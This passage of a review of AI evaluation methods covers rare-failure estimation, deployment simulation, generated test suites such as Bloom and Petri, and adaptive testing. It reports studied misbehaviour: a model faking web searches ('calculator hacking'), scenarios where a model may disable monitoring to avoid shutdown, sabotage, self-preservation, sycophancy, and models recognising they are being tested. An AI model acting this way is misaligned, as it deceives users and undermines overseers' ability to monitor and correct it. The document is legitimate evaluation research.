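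Evaluators also use partial pooling to save computing time. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), sampling stops early on items where the model behaves consistently, which leaves more runs for the uncertain ones. This is sensible for estimating an average, but an item the model fails once in 1,000 runs will almost always look consistent after 20.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Estimating rates far below $3/n$ takes more information than a count of failures. Jones and colleagues, for example, use the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled output to a given query shows the behaviour. A query that passes may still have an elicitation probability of 1%. Evaluators can therefore measure how close the riskiest queries came to failing even when none failed, and can use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate from them.

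Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at high scores:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds follows from setting $S = 1/n$:

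$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

$Q_p(n)$ is the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ queries. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 scores above $-2.0$ and one in 1,000 scores above $-1.5$, which correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the top score by 0.5. The forecast elicitation probability for the riskiest query is then 6.6% among 10,000 queries and 19% among 100,000, compared with about 1% for the riskiest query in the test.

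To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They split these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the riskiest query in the simulated deployments. They tested four Claude models. The elicitation probability was usually the chance that a model would produce one specific sentence, which they could calculate without sampling.

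The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the others were very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Jones and colleagues also used a test of 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one bad output among up to 500,000. The average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they measured elicitation probabilities by sampling answers repeatedly, and the average error was 0.17.

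These results cover extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but didn't test that. They also assume a straight line. Extreme value theory allows three types of tail, and they argue for the one that gives a straight line by analogy with how language models improve during training.

The forecast applies only to queries produced by the same process as the test queries, so the line describes the wrong population if users phrase their requests differently. Even if the distribution stays the same, the forecast can fail because the test happens to miss a rare type of query. Suppose one query in 20,000 is of a special kind that elicits the behaviour half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of including none. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary queries, and the line fitted to them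 would give no information about the special ones.

### Importance sampling for rare outputs

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling is expensive when they are small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They sample outputs from a second model, the proposal $q$, which produces harmful outputs more often than the original model $p$. Then they weight each harmful output by how much more or less likely it was under the original:

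$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim q(\cdot \mid c).$$

Here $c$ is the query, $x_i$ is a sampled output, and $h$ is 1 if an automated judge labels the output harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the proposal does so once in five. About 100 of 500 samples from the proposal will be harmful, each with a weight of around 0.0005, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001$. If we instead drew 500 samples from the original model, we would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

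Angell and colleagues tested the method on five open-weight models with 313 harmful requests. They report that it matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. The evidence is weakest for probabilities that low, because the reference estimates used 10,000 direct samples, which would contain only one harmful output on average. They also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful output. The results do show that a single answer can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 10,000 samples per request produced at least one harmful answer for 74%.

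The estimate applies only to one exact wording of one query. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, rewording one request raised the estimate from about $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to 0.0015. Language models can therefore violate the assumption that nearby inputs have similar success rates, at least when nearness is measured by meaning.

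To predict risk on unseen queries, Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities for 30% of 7,725 paraphrases and used them to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but the split was random, so both groups contained paraphrases of almost all the same requests. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method predicts risk on new kinds of request.

A gap in the proposal is harder to notice. Suppose the original model produces two types of harmful output, each with probability $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and the proposal produces one of them often but the other only once in a million samples. In about 1,999 of every 2,000 runs of 500 samples, the second type won't appear, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In the remaining run, a single output with a weight of 50 will push the estimate to about 10%. The estimator is correct on average, but almost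 every run gives an estimate that is too low, and the samples in those runs show no sign of the problem.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that existing methods for building a good proposal depend on samples that already show the rare event. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no separate proposal because it samples only from the original model. The method periodically shifts the sampling budget towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the event.

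According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over queries instead of outputs often finds no query that triggers the rarest target behaviours, so its estimate is zero.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Angell and colleagues' method needs access to a model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and responses. They divide a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events and each contains the next, then

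$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\, P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

One of their events was a response of at least 6,000 tokens (word fragments) from Claude Sonnet 4.6. They began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 492 tokens. Each prompt came from a point in a space of random numbers, so they moved the points behind those 100 prompts in small random steps and rejected any step whose response fell below 492 tokens. In the resulting set, the longest tenth had at least 1,022 tokens. One more round raised the threshold to 2,243. In the final set, 23.3% of responses reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimate was

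$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.233 = 0.000233.$$

This took 3,700 responses. Direct sampling would be expected to find fewer than one example of the behaviour in that many. The two methods agreed in the four settings where Eshra and colleagues also ran direct sampling, and they claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by that comparison.

The estimate applies to an artificial distribution of prompts, each a string of 40 tokens that the method picks by matching random points to the vocabulary of a small language model. Changing that small model changes the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the estimated chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one vocabulary and 0.93% with another. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a sign that they don't closely resemble normal requests.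 Eshra and colleagues say their figures compare models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how common a behaviour is among users.

The method also needs a graded measure of severity. Response length is one, because a long answer is a step towards a very long one. A sudden failure, such as an agent deleting the wrong database, may have no milder versions to guide the search. The early stages could also miss a separate group of prompts that leads to the same event by a different route, which would make the estimate too low.

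### Replaying real conversations

Another approach is to sample from something close to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Language-model graders with fixed instructions then measure the rate of each known kind, and do the same for real traffic after the release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this as a complement to targeted evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find failures).

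The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, because many rates barely changed. It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

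The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools respond. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error from using the previous model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5.

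Replacing recent conversations with a worse reference distribution, the public WildChat collection from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Even the recent sample left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so its estimates don't cover them.

Real conversations have the advantage that models rarely recognise them as tests. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of both real and simulated conversations. A clean result on a conventional suite may therefore reflect how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

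An audit for unknown kinds of failure can't reliably detect rates as low as the rule of three suggests. With about 700,000 conversations, $3/n$ is 0.0004%, but Williams and colleagues give a detection threshold of 0.00286%, nearly seven times as high. They assume that the audit detects a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurs at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. They set the threshold at $20/n$ because a kind that occurs 20 times on average has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The evidence that the audit is this sensitive is thin. The main example is calculator hacking, which the audit would have found before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

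A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, which works only if evaluators know which conversations are risky. They add that even this may not reveal failures that depend on a new model's new abilities, because old conversations may never require them.

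### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Developers can fix a known failure or prepare for it, so the remaining concern may be that the next conversation reveals a new one. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate of this probability, known as the Good-Turing estimate:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $N_1$ is the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once in $n$ observations. If any one observation is set aside, its failure type is new to the rest only if that type appears nowhere else. The share of such observations therefore estimates how often the next one will bring something new. If 12 failure types have appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance of a new type in the next session is about 1.2%.

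Developers usually check such figures repeatedly and stop testing once the result looks good enough, which makes an ordinary 95% bound too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that remains valid whenever the developer stops. It works because the probability of a new type can only fall as more types become known, so past sessions provide a bound for future ones.

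One study tested a method for bounding the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure. The researchers identified 538 types of failure in about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, then treated those sessions as the whole population and drew from them repeatedly. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type was below 10%. At most about a fifth of the sessions contained any failure, but most types were so rare that new ones kept appearing. Having an automated judge do most of the labelling cut the number of reliable labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

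The result depends on how finely the evaluator divides failures into types. Counting "deleted a file" and "deleted a database" as one type lowers the chance of a new type without making the agent safer. The guarantee also applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. Li and colleagues extend it to a different mix with density-ratio weights. The developer must know these weights exactly, and they must have an upper limit. The extended bound still doesn't cover failures involving a tool that first becomes available on release day.

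## Generated test items

Many of the gaps described so far exist because items are expensive to make, but language models can now write them cheaply. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, generated 1,854 exam problems for $515, or about 28 cents each. At that price, evaluators can afford much larger suites. Whether 10,000 generated items reach more of the input space than 100 did depends on how the generator selects what to write.

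### Early generators

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2022) used language models to write tests of other models' behaviour. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom et al., 2024) builds benchmarks through a search. Within a broad subject such as history, GPT-4 proposes narrow topics, retrieves Wikipedia articles about them and writes questions from the articles. The model under test answers without seeing the articles. Given the model's accuracy on each topic, GPT-4 then proposes new topics that are likely to be harder. The search is designed to find topics that are difficult, spread models' scores apart and rank models differently from existing benchmarks.

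The feedback was necessary because GPT-4 on its own tended to propose well-known topics, which were too easy. With feedback, AutoBencher produced about 4,000 items in six domains, and models made 22% more errors on them than on existing benchmarks. Gemini Pro, one of the strongest models on existing history tests, did worse than some much smaller models on questions about the Permian extinction and Fordism. A search like this can prove that a weakness exists but can't show how common weaknesses are, because it keeps the topics on which models do badly.

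### Bloom's four stages

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025 for measuring behaviours that have no answer key, such as flattery or sabotage. The researcher supplies a configuration file with a description of the behaviour, a few example conversations if available, and settings such as the length of each conversation. Language models then carry out the rest of the evaluation in four stages.

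Bloom can test for behaviours such as delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's false beliefs. In the first stage, understanding, a model reads a description and examples of the behaviour and writes a detailed account of what it is and how it arises. In the second, ideation, a model writes scenarios that specify the situation, the user, the tested model's instructions and any tools. One user might believe that they communicate telepathically with their pet. In the third, rollout, a model plays the user, invents the results of any tools, and adapts its messages to the tested model's replies. In the fourth, judgment, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. A meta-judge model then reports on the whole suite. Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

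A diversity setting controls how many scenarios are distinct. For a suite of 50 conversations with diversity 0.2, the ideation model writes ten scenarios and alters each one four times, which gives five versions of each. The meta-judge's diversity ratings rose and fell with this setting. But the meta-judge rates only the scenarios in the suite, so its ratings don't show which kinds are missing.

Bloom writes new scenarios on every run, and its simulated user reacts to each reply, so two models are not normally tested on identical items. Researchers who need identical wording can fix it for single-turn conversations.

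### Bloom's results

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for delusional sycophancy, sabotage on instruction, self-preservation and bias towards their own work. They generated three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, 19,200 in total, and say that the four benchmarks took only a few days to design and generate. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.00 for sycophancy and for sabotage, but 0.43 for favouring its own work. DeepSeek V3's rates ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. Kimi K2 Thinking had a rate of 0.02 for sycophancy, but 0.42 to 0.74 for the other three behaviours.

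The three suites for each model usually gave similar rates, so Bloom is fairly repeatable. However, the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote the scenarios, played the users and judged the transcripts every time, so repeating a suite can't reveal errors that all the repetitions share.

Nobody knows how often these models really show the behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on versions of Claude Sonnet 4 or 3.7 that they had instructed to show ten quirks, such as defending the moral worth of inanimate objects. They compared each with the ordinary model, and Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. The test was easy in one respect, because Bloom looked for each quirk using the same description that the quirky model had been given. It shows that Bloom can detect a strong behaviour that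 somebody has already described, but not that it can find an unexpected one.

Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with theirs, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. GPT-5's correlation was only 0.47, but the researchers had refined the judging instructions based on the mistakes of Claude models. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The true correlation is probably below 0.86, because Opus 4.1 was the best of 11 candidates on the same transcripts. Its scores differed from the human scores mostly in the middle of the scale, where differences matter less for a rate based on a threshold.

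### Petri's wider search

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an earlier tool that explores many kinds of situation in search of any worrying behaviour, whereas Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour appears. Each test starts from a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of a scenario. One seed instruction tells an "auditor" model to pose as a hospital administrator and plant a memo revealing that managers will shut down AI systems that recommend expensive treatments. The tested model can switch off the monitoring, and the test checks whether it does. If one approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user.

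Petri's first release had 111 seed instructions and results for 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 instructions, covering situations such as collusion between AI agents, for a total of 181. It cautions that absolute scores mean little because they depend on the largely arbitrary number of instructions that could provoke a given behaviour. If ten of the 111 instructions could provoke deception and a model deceived in half of those, its average would be 4.5%. Adding 70 instructions that never provoke deception would lower it to 2.8% with no change in the model. Comparisons between models on the same instructions are more meaningful.

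The two tools are complementary, and Anthropic integrated Bloom into Petri's third version, which the nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops.

While working on Petri, Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at turning one human-written instruction into many similar ones. The items that are easy to generate are therefore mainly variants, which contain less information than the same number of independent items.

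### Fifty conversations from ten scenarios

Suppose a suite has $n$ conversations in groups of $m$, with each group built from one scenario. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result and $r$ the correlation between two results from the same scenario. The total for one group has variance $m\sigma^2$ from the individual results, plus $m(m-1)r\sigma^2$ from the pairs. Adding up the $n/m$ groups and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the suite's average:

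$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\,r\big].$$

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of conversations by it gives the number of unrelated conversations that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

The same correction was used earlier for items built from templates. In Bloom's example of 50 conversations, made from ten scenarios in five versions each, an assumed correlation of 0.5 between versions gives an effective sample size of $50 / (1 + 4 \times 0.5) \approx 17$. The standard error of an elicitation rate near 50% is then about 12 percentage points, compared with 7 if all 50 conversations were independent.

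| Suite | Conversations | Worth if $r = 0.1$ | Worth if $r = 0.5$ | Worth if $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 1 version each | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 scenarios, 5 versions each | 50 | 36 | 17 | 11 |
| 10 scenarios, 50 versions each | 500 | 85 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 scenarios, 1 version each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With ten scenarios and $r = 0.5$, any number of versions provides at most as much information as $10/0.5 = 20$ unrelated conversations. Fifty separate scenarios are therefore more informative than 500 conversations built from ten.

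The correlation is the share of the variation that comes from differences between scenarios. It is 0 if every scenario elicits the behaviour equally often and 1 if each scenario always or never elicits it. Bloom's results suggest that it is well above 0. When Gupta and colleagues repeated each scenario five times, some consistently elicited the behaviour, others consistently did not, and only those with middling scores varied between repeats. Five altered versions of the same scenario showed the same pattern.

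In Petri's first release, each model's 2,775 scores also cover only 111 situations. Five auditors each worked through the same 111 instructions, producing 555 transcripts, and five judges scored every transcript. Using several auditors and judges is worthwhile because it averages out their individual quirks.

Even a suite of separate scenarios measures behavior only in the kinds of situation that the generator writes. Suppose one kind of conversation makes up 20% of real use, and an assistant misbehaves in 50% of those conversations and 5% of all others. Its overall rate of misbehavior is 14%. If the generator never writes that kind of conversation, the suite's estimate will approach 5% as items are added, and its margin of error will shrink. Only items of the missing kind can correct this error.

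### Generating to a plan

One remedy is to decide in advance which topics the items should cover. FLAME, built by Islam and colleagues, does this with textbooks. A subject expert chooses the books, and their 84 chapters, which span machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance, become the list of competencies to test. For each chapter, Gemini 3.1 Pro builds a chain of reasoning steps from the chapter's concepts, then writes a multiple-choice question that the chain answers. Claude Opus 4.6 checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch.

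Islam and colleagues measure how evenly the items are spread with normalised entropy. If a share $p_j$ of the items tests competency $j$, and there are $N$ competencies, it is

$$\frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log N}.$$

It equals 1 when every competency has the same number of items and 0 when all items belong to one competency. To place older benchmarks on the same scale, Islam and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to assign each benchmark item to one of FLAME's competencies.

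| Subject | Benchmark | Items | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | FLAME | 970 | 0.98 |
| | MMLU-Pro (relevant part) | 85 | 0.81 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam (relevant part) | 21 | 0.68 |
| Corporate finance | FLAME | 685 | 0.997 |
| | xFinBench | 537 | 0.84 |
| | BizBench | 387 | 0.61 |
| Personal finance | FLAME | 199 | 0.96 |
| | xFinBench | 441 | 0.69 |
| | BizBench | 357 | 0.74 |

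In personal finance, FLAME's 199 items are spread much more evenly than xFinBench's 441, so the larger benchmark covers the list of competencies less well. Some of the other differences come from size alone. Twenty-one items can reach at most 21 competencies, so if machine learning had 60, their highest possible score would be 0.74.

FLAME's near-perfect entropy is partly a result of its design, since it generates items chapter by chapter and also measures coverage by chapter. The entropy reflects how closely the generator followed its plan. It doesn't measure whether the textbooks include everything a finance adviser needs, or account for types of question that FLAME leaves out, such as easy problems and open-ended ones. Even with items spread evenly, chapter scores are imprecise, because an average of about 22 items per chapter gives a model's score on one chapter a standard error of around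 10 points. Islam and colleagues found that the ranking of models on single competencies often differs from the overall ranking, but chance alone would produce many such differences.

*CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) generates questions for testing AI agents that search a company's documents, and plans them along several factors at once. Models infer a set of likely users from the documents alone and group related passages into clusters. The generator then works through documents with few questions so far, using quotas for how many search steps an answer should take. It also makes unanswerable questions by editing good ones, for example by adding a false premise or removing the detail that made the request clear.

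Their main measure of diversity applies the entropy formula to combinations of three factors: which of eight kinds of question is asked, whether the answer needs several files, and whether it needs several steps. This is stricter than measuring each factor separately. For example, the four items in the suite described earlier take different values on each of its ten factors, so the suite has the maximum entropy of 1 on every factor, but its entropy over all $4^{10}$ combinations is only 0.1.

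On five document collections, CoverSynth's sets scored 0.77 to 0.91 on this measure, and the existing question sets scored 0.35 to 0.70. The existing sets left 31% to 59% of the passage clusters without any question, compared with 0% to 18% for CoverSynth. Here too, the number of questions was a poor guide to coverage. For one collection of company policies, 685 human-written questions missed 57% of the clusters, while 147 generated ones missed 2%.

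The comparison favours CoverSynth in two ways. For the three collections that came with their own questions, Sharma and colleagues filled 40% of the collection with extra documents that those questions don't draw on, so some of the gaps were built in. They also measured how well each set represents different users against a list of users that CoverSynth had inferred. CoverSynth did worse on one measure in a collection of legal documents, where only 76% of the documents were in a cluster with at least five of its questions, compared with 99% for the existing set. Its questions covered nearly the whole collection, but there were too few in some parts to measure performance there.

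The generated questions were harder as well. On the company policies, every system found all the right documents every time for 91% of the human-written questions but for only 12% of the generated ones. The added difficulty can make it easier to tell systems apart, but it doesn't show that employees would ask such questions.

### Faulty items

Generated items are useful only if they are sound, and checking them takes far more work than writing them. FLAME's experts spent 118 hours on 290 problems, about 24 minutes each, and at that speed checking all 1,854 would take about 740 hours. In random samples, they found wrong answers in 3 of 100 machine-learning problems and in none of 102 finance problems. Islam and colleagues compare these rates with published estimates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU, two older benchmarks written by people. The finance result supports a lower error rate than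 in those benchmarks, but the machine-learning result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of item quality, *BenchBench*, which treats writing a benchmark as a task in itself. They summarised four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, as "domain cards" that list subfields and typical terms. Six models, plus two more for one of the nine versions, wrote new items from the cards under quotas for topic, format, difficulty and the share of deliberately tricky questions. After each batch, the system requested more items to fill any unmet quotas. At least ten models then answered every item, and automatic checks discarded items that were ambiguous, malformed or had wrong answer keys, leaving 14,893 of 16,669.

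The models differed a good deal in how well they wrote test items. The checks discarded 3.5% of GPT-5-mini's items and 14.1% of Qwen3-Next's. When a model had more items discarded, its remaining items also tended to be worse at separating strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62), but six writers are too few to rule out chance. A model's skill at answering questions was only moderately correlated with its skill at writing them (0.37).

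Discarding bad items also changes coverage. The checks removed 4% of the items labelled easiest but 20% of those labelled hardest, and 8% of the ordinary items but 19% of the tricky ones. The system had filled its quotas before these checks and did not replace the items they removed. The final set therefore has the fewest items at the hard end, where they are most needed to test strong models.

Two people independently audited 150 items. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 of the 146 items that both finished labelling, or 3.4%. They gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the items, mainly because both passed nearly everything. They disagreed on four items, so both flagged only one of the five flawed items. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32. For finer ratings of ambiguity, solvability, formatting and the correctness of the answer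 key, it ranged from −0.88 to 0.02. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to nearly all ratings being high, and they treat only the fatal flaws as quantitative evidence. The flaw rate is probably low, but the audit is only weak evidence of how low.

### What a generator leaves out

The main objection to generated items is that their coverage is limited by the taxonomy and the generator's habits. The taxonomy is the list of categories and factors from which the pipeline takes its quotas. If it omits a kind of input, the suite will have no items of that kind, but coverage measured against the taxonomy may still be 100%. BenchBench has this limitation because its domain cards inherit the coverage and biases of the four benchmarks they summarise. Its 16,669 items were not meant to test law or physics, and generating more items from the same cards would not add those subjects.

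Even within a single category, such as political questions, a generator's training makes some questions far more likely than others. Gupta and colleagues had different models write 100 political questions each. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, as were Claude Opus 4.1's when it could search the web. Grok 4's leaned more towards the Democratic side than any other model's. An evaluator measuring political bias with Bloom would therefore be running a different test depending on which model wrote the questions.

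The choice of model to play the user also affects the scores. Gupta and colleagues had four models play the user in the same scenarios, written by Opus 4.1, with quirky and ordinary versions of Claude. One quirk was to become increasingly cheerful as the conversation went on. With GPT-5 as the user, the quirky and ordinary models differed by only one point on the ten-point scale, while with the other three they differed by about six. Changing the evaluator's reasoning effort also changed how four Claude models ranked on self-preference. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.38 across the effort levels, although Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setting.

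Simulated users don't sound much like people either. Anthropic compared the messages of Petri's auditor with a large collection of real chats and found that the auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often and "genuine" 183 times as often, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some of this reflects the subject matter, since audits often cover topics like consciousness that ordinary users seldom raise. But a model that has learned to recognise such phrasing may also realise it is being tested. In Petri 2.0, rewriting the instructions and filtering out unrealistic messages cut by a median of 47% the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested.

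There is some evidence that comparisons between models hold when a different model writes the test items. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four areas and by GPT-5.4 in three others. Each family of tested models showed the same characteristic pattern in all seven. The study can't establish whether absolute rates depend on the writer, because the two writers never covered the same area.

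Using several generators helps cancel their habits only if those habits differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested this with 25 models, each giving 50 answers to the same open-ended request. The 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models on average. That number would be one if every model had a style entirely its own, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. So the models overlap a good deal but are far from identical.

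Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the stronger conclusions of that work. Four kinds of reanalysis contradicted its best-known example, that models' metaphors for time fall into just two groups. They also object that it compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to be less alike. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but much of the similarity came from answering the same question. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. Evaluators can increase variety by explicitly asking for it, but five generators are probably equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Neither study looked at test scenarios, though, and AutoBencher's tendency to choose well-known topics is more direct evidence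 of a problem there.

Defenders of generated items can reply that a written taxonomy is an advantage because others can read, criticise and extend it. In a hand-collected benchmark the taxonomy is usually implicit, as in the collection of film reviews that was used to represent all sentiment analysis. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, builds each Petri scenario by choosing a setting for each of four factors: the motivation for the research, the research activity, the threat of replacement and the model's autonomy. Anyone can see which combinations the tests include and propose a fifth factor. With a list like this, an evaluator can also use a covering array, as ASTRAL's users can, instead of leaving the combinations to the generator.

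*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) shows how much an added factor can change a model's scores. It extends Bloom with the user's country, using 12 countries from Nigeria to Germany, and tests 13 models on six behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 out of 10 for political bias when no country was specified, and 2.72 across the 12 countries. The scenarios without a country centred on the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while the others raised matters such as religion and colonial history. Omitting the country can also understate a behaviour, as with Kimi K2, whose sabotage score rose from 4.67 to 8.31 once the scenarios specified a country.

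These are the largest gaps among 78 model-behaviour pairs, and each score without a country comes from only nine conversations, so chance probably accounts for part of some gaps. The gap for Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be due to chance, with a 95% interval of 5.32 to 6.78 points. The model may be less biased elsewhere than in America, or the new scenarios may have been less provocative. Either way, the original suite was uninformative about users outside America, and no one could have seen this from its results.

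The reply therefore holds only for omissions that somebody thinks of. Ayad and colleagues had to suspect that country mattered before they could test it, and extending the taxonomy did not change the generator's tendencies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios for all 12 countries in English, so the suite tests how models treat Claude's portrayal of a Nigerian or Egyptian user.

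## Adaptive testing

An evaluator with 10,000 items doesn't have to run all of them on every model. A model that solves graduate-level physics problems will almost certainly pass a test of long division, so running the long-division items costs money and reveals almost nothing. Computerised adaptive testing, a technique from educational exams, uses item response theory (IRT) to choose each item based on the test-taker's earlier answers.

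### How much one answer reveals

In the two-parameter version of IRT, an AI model of ability $\theta$ passes an item with probability $p = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$. Let $y$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The log-probability of the answer is $y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ works out to $a(y - p)$. A steep slope means that the answer strongly favours some abilities over nearby ones. The variance of this slope is the item's Fisher information:

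$$I(\theta) = a^2\, p\,(1-p).$$

An item's information peaks at $a^2/4$, when its difficulty equals the AI model's ability. If outcomes are independent once ability is known, the items' information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about $1/\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}$.

An item with discrimination 1 carries information of 0.25 when its difficulty matches the AI model's ability. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of $1/0.3^2 \approx 11.1$, or 45 such items. If every item is three units harder than the model's ability, the model passes 4.7% of them, each item carries information of 0.045, and the same precision requires 246 items.

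| Gap between ability and difficulty | Information ($a=1$) | Items for a standard error of 0.3 | Information ($a=3$) | Items for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 45 | 2.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 57 | 0.41 | 28 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 106 | 0.022 | 501 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 246 | 0.0011 | about 10,000 |

Steep items quickly become less informative as the gap between their difficulty and the AI model's ability grows, so an evaluator can use them well only after getting a rough estimate of that ability.

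### The algorithm

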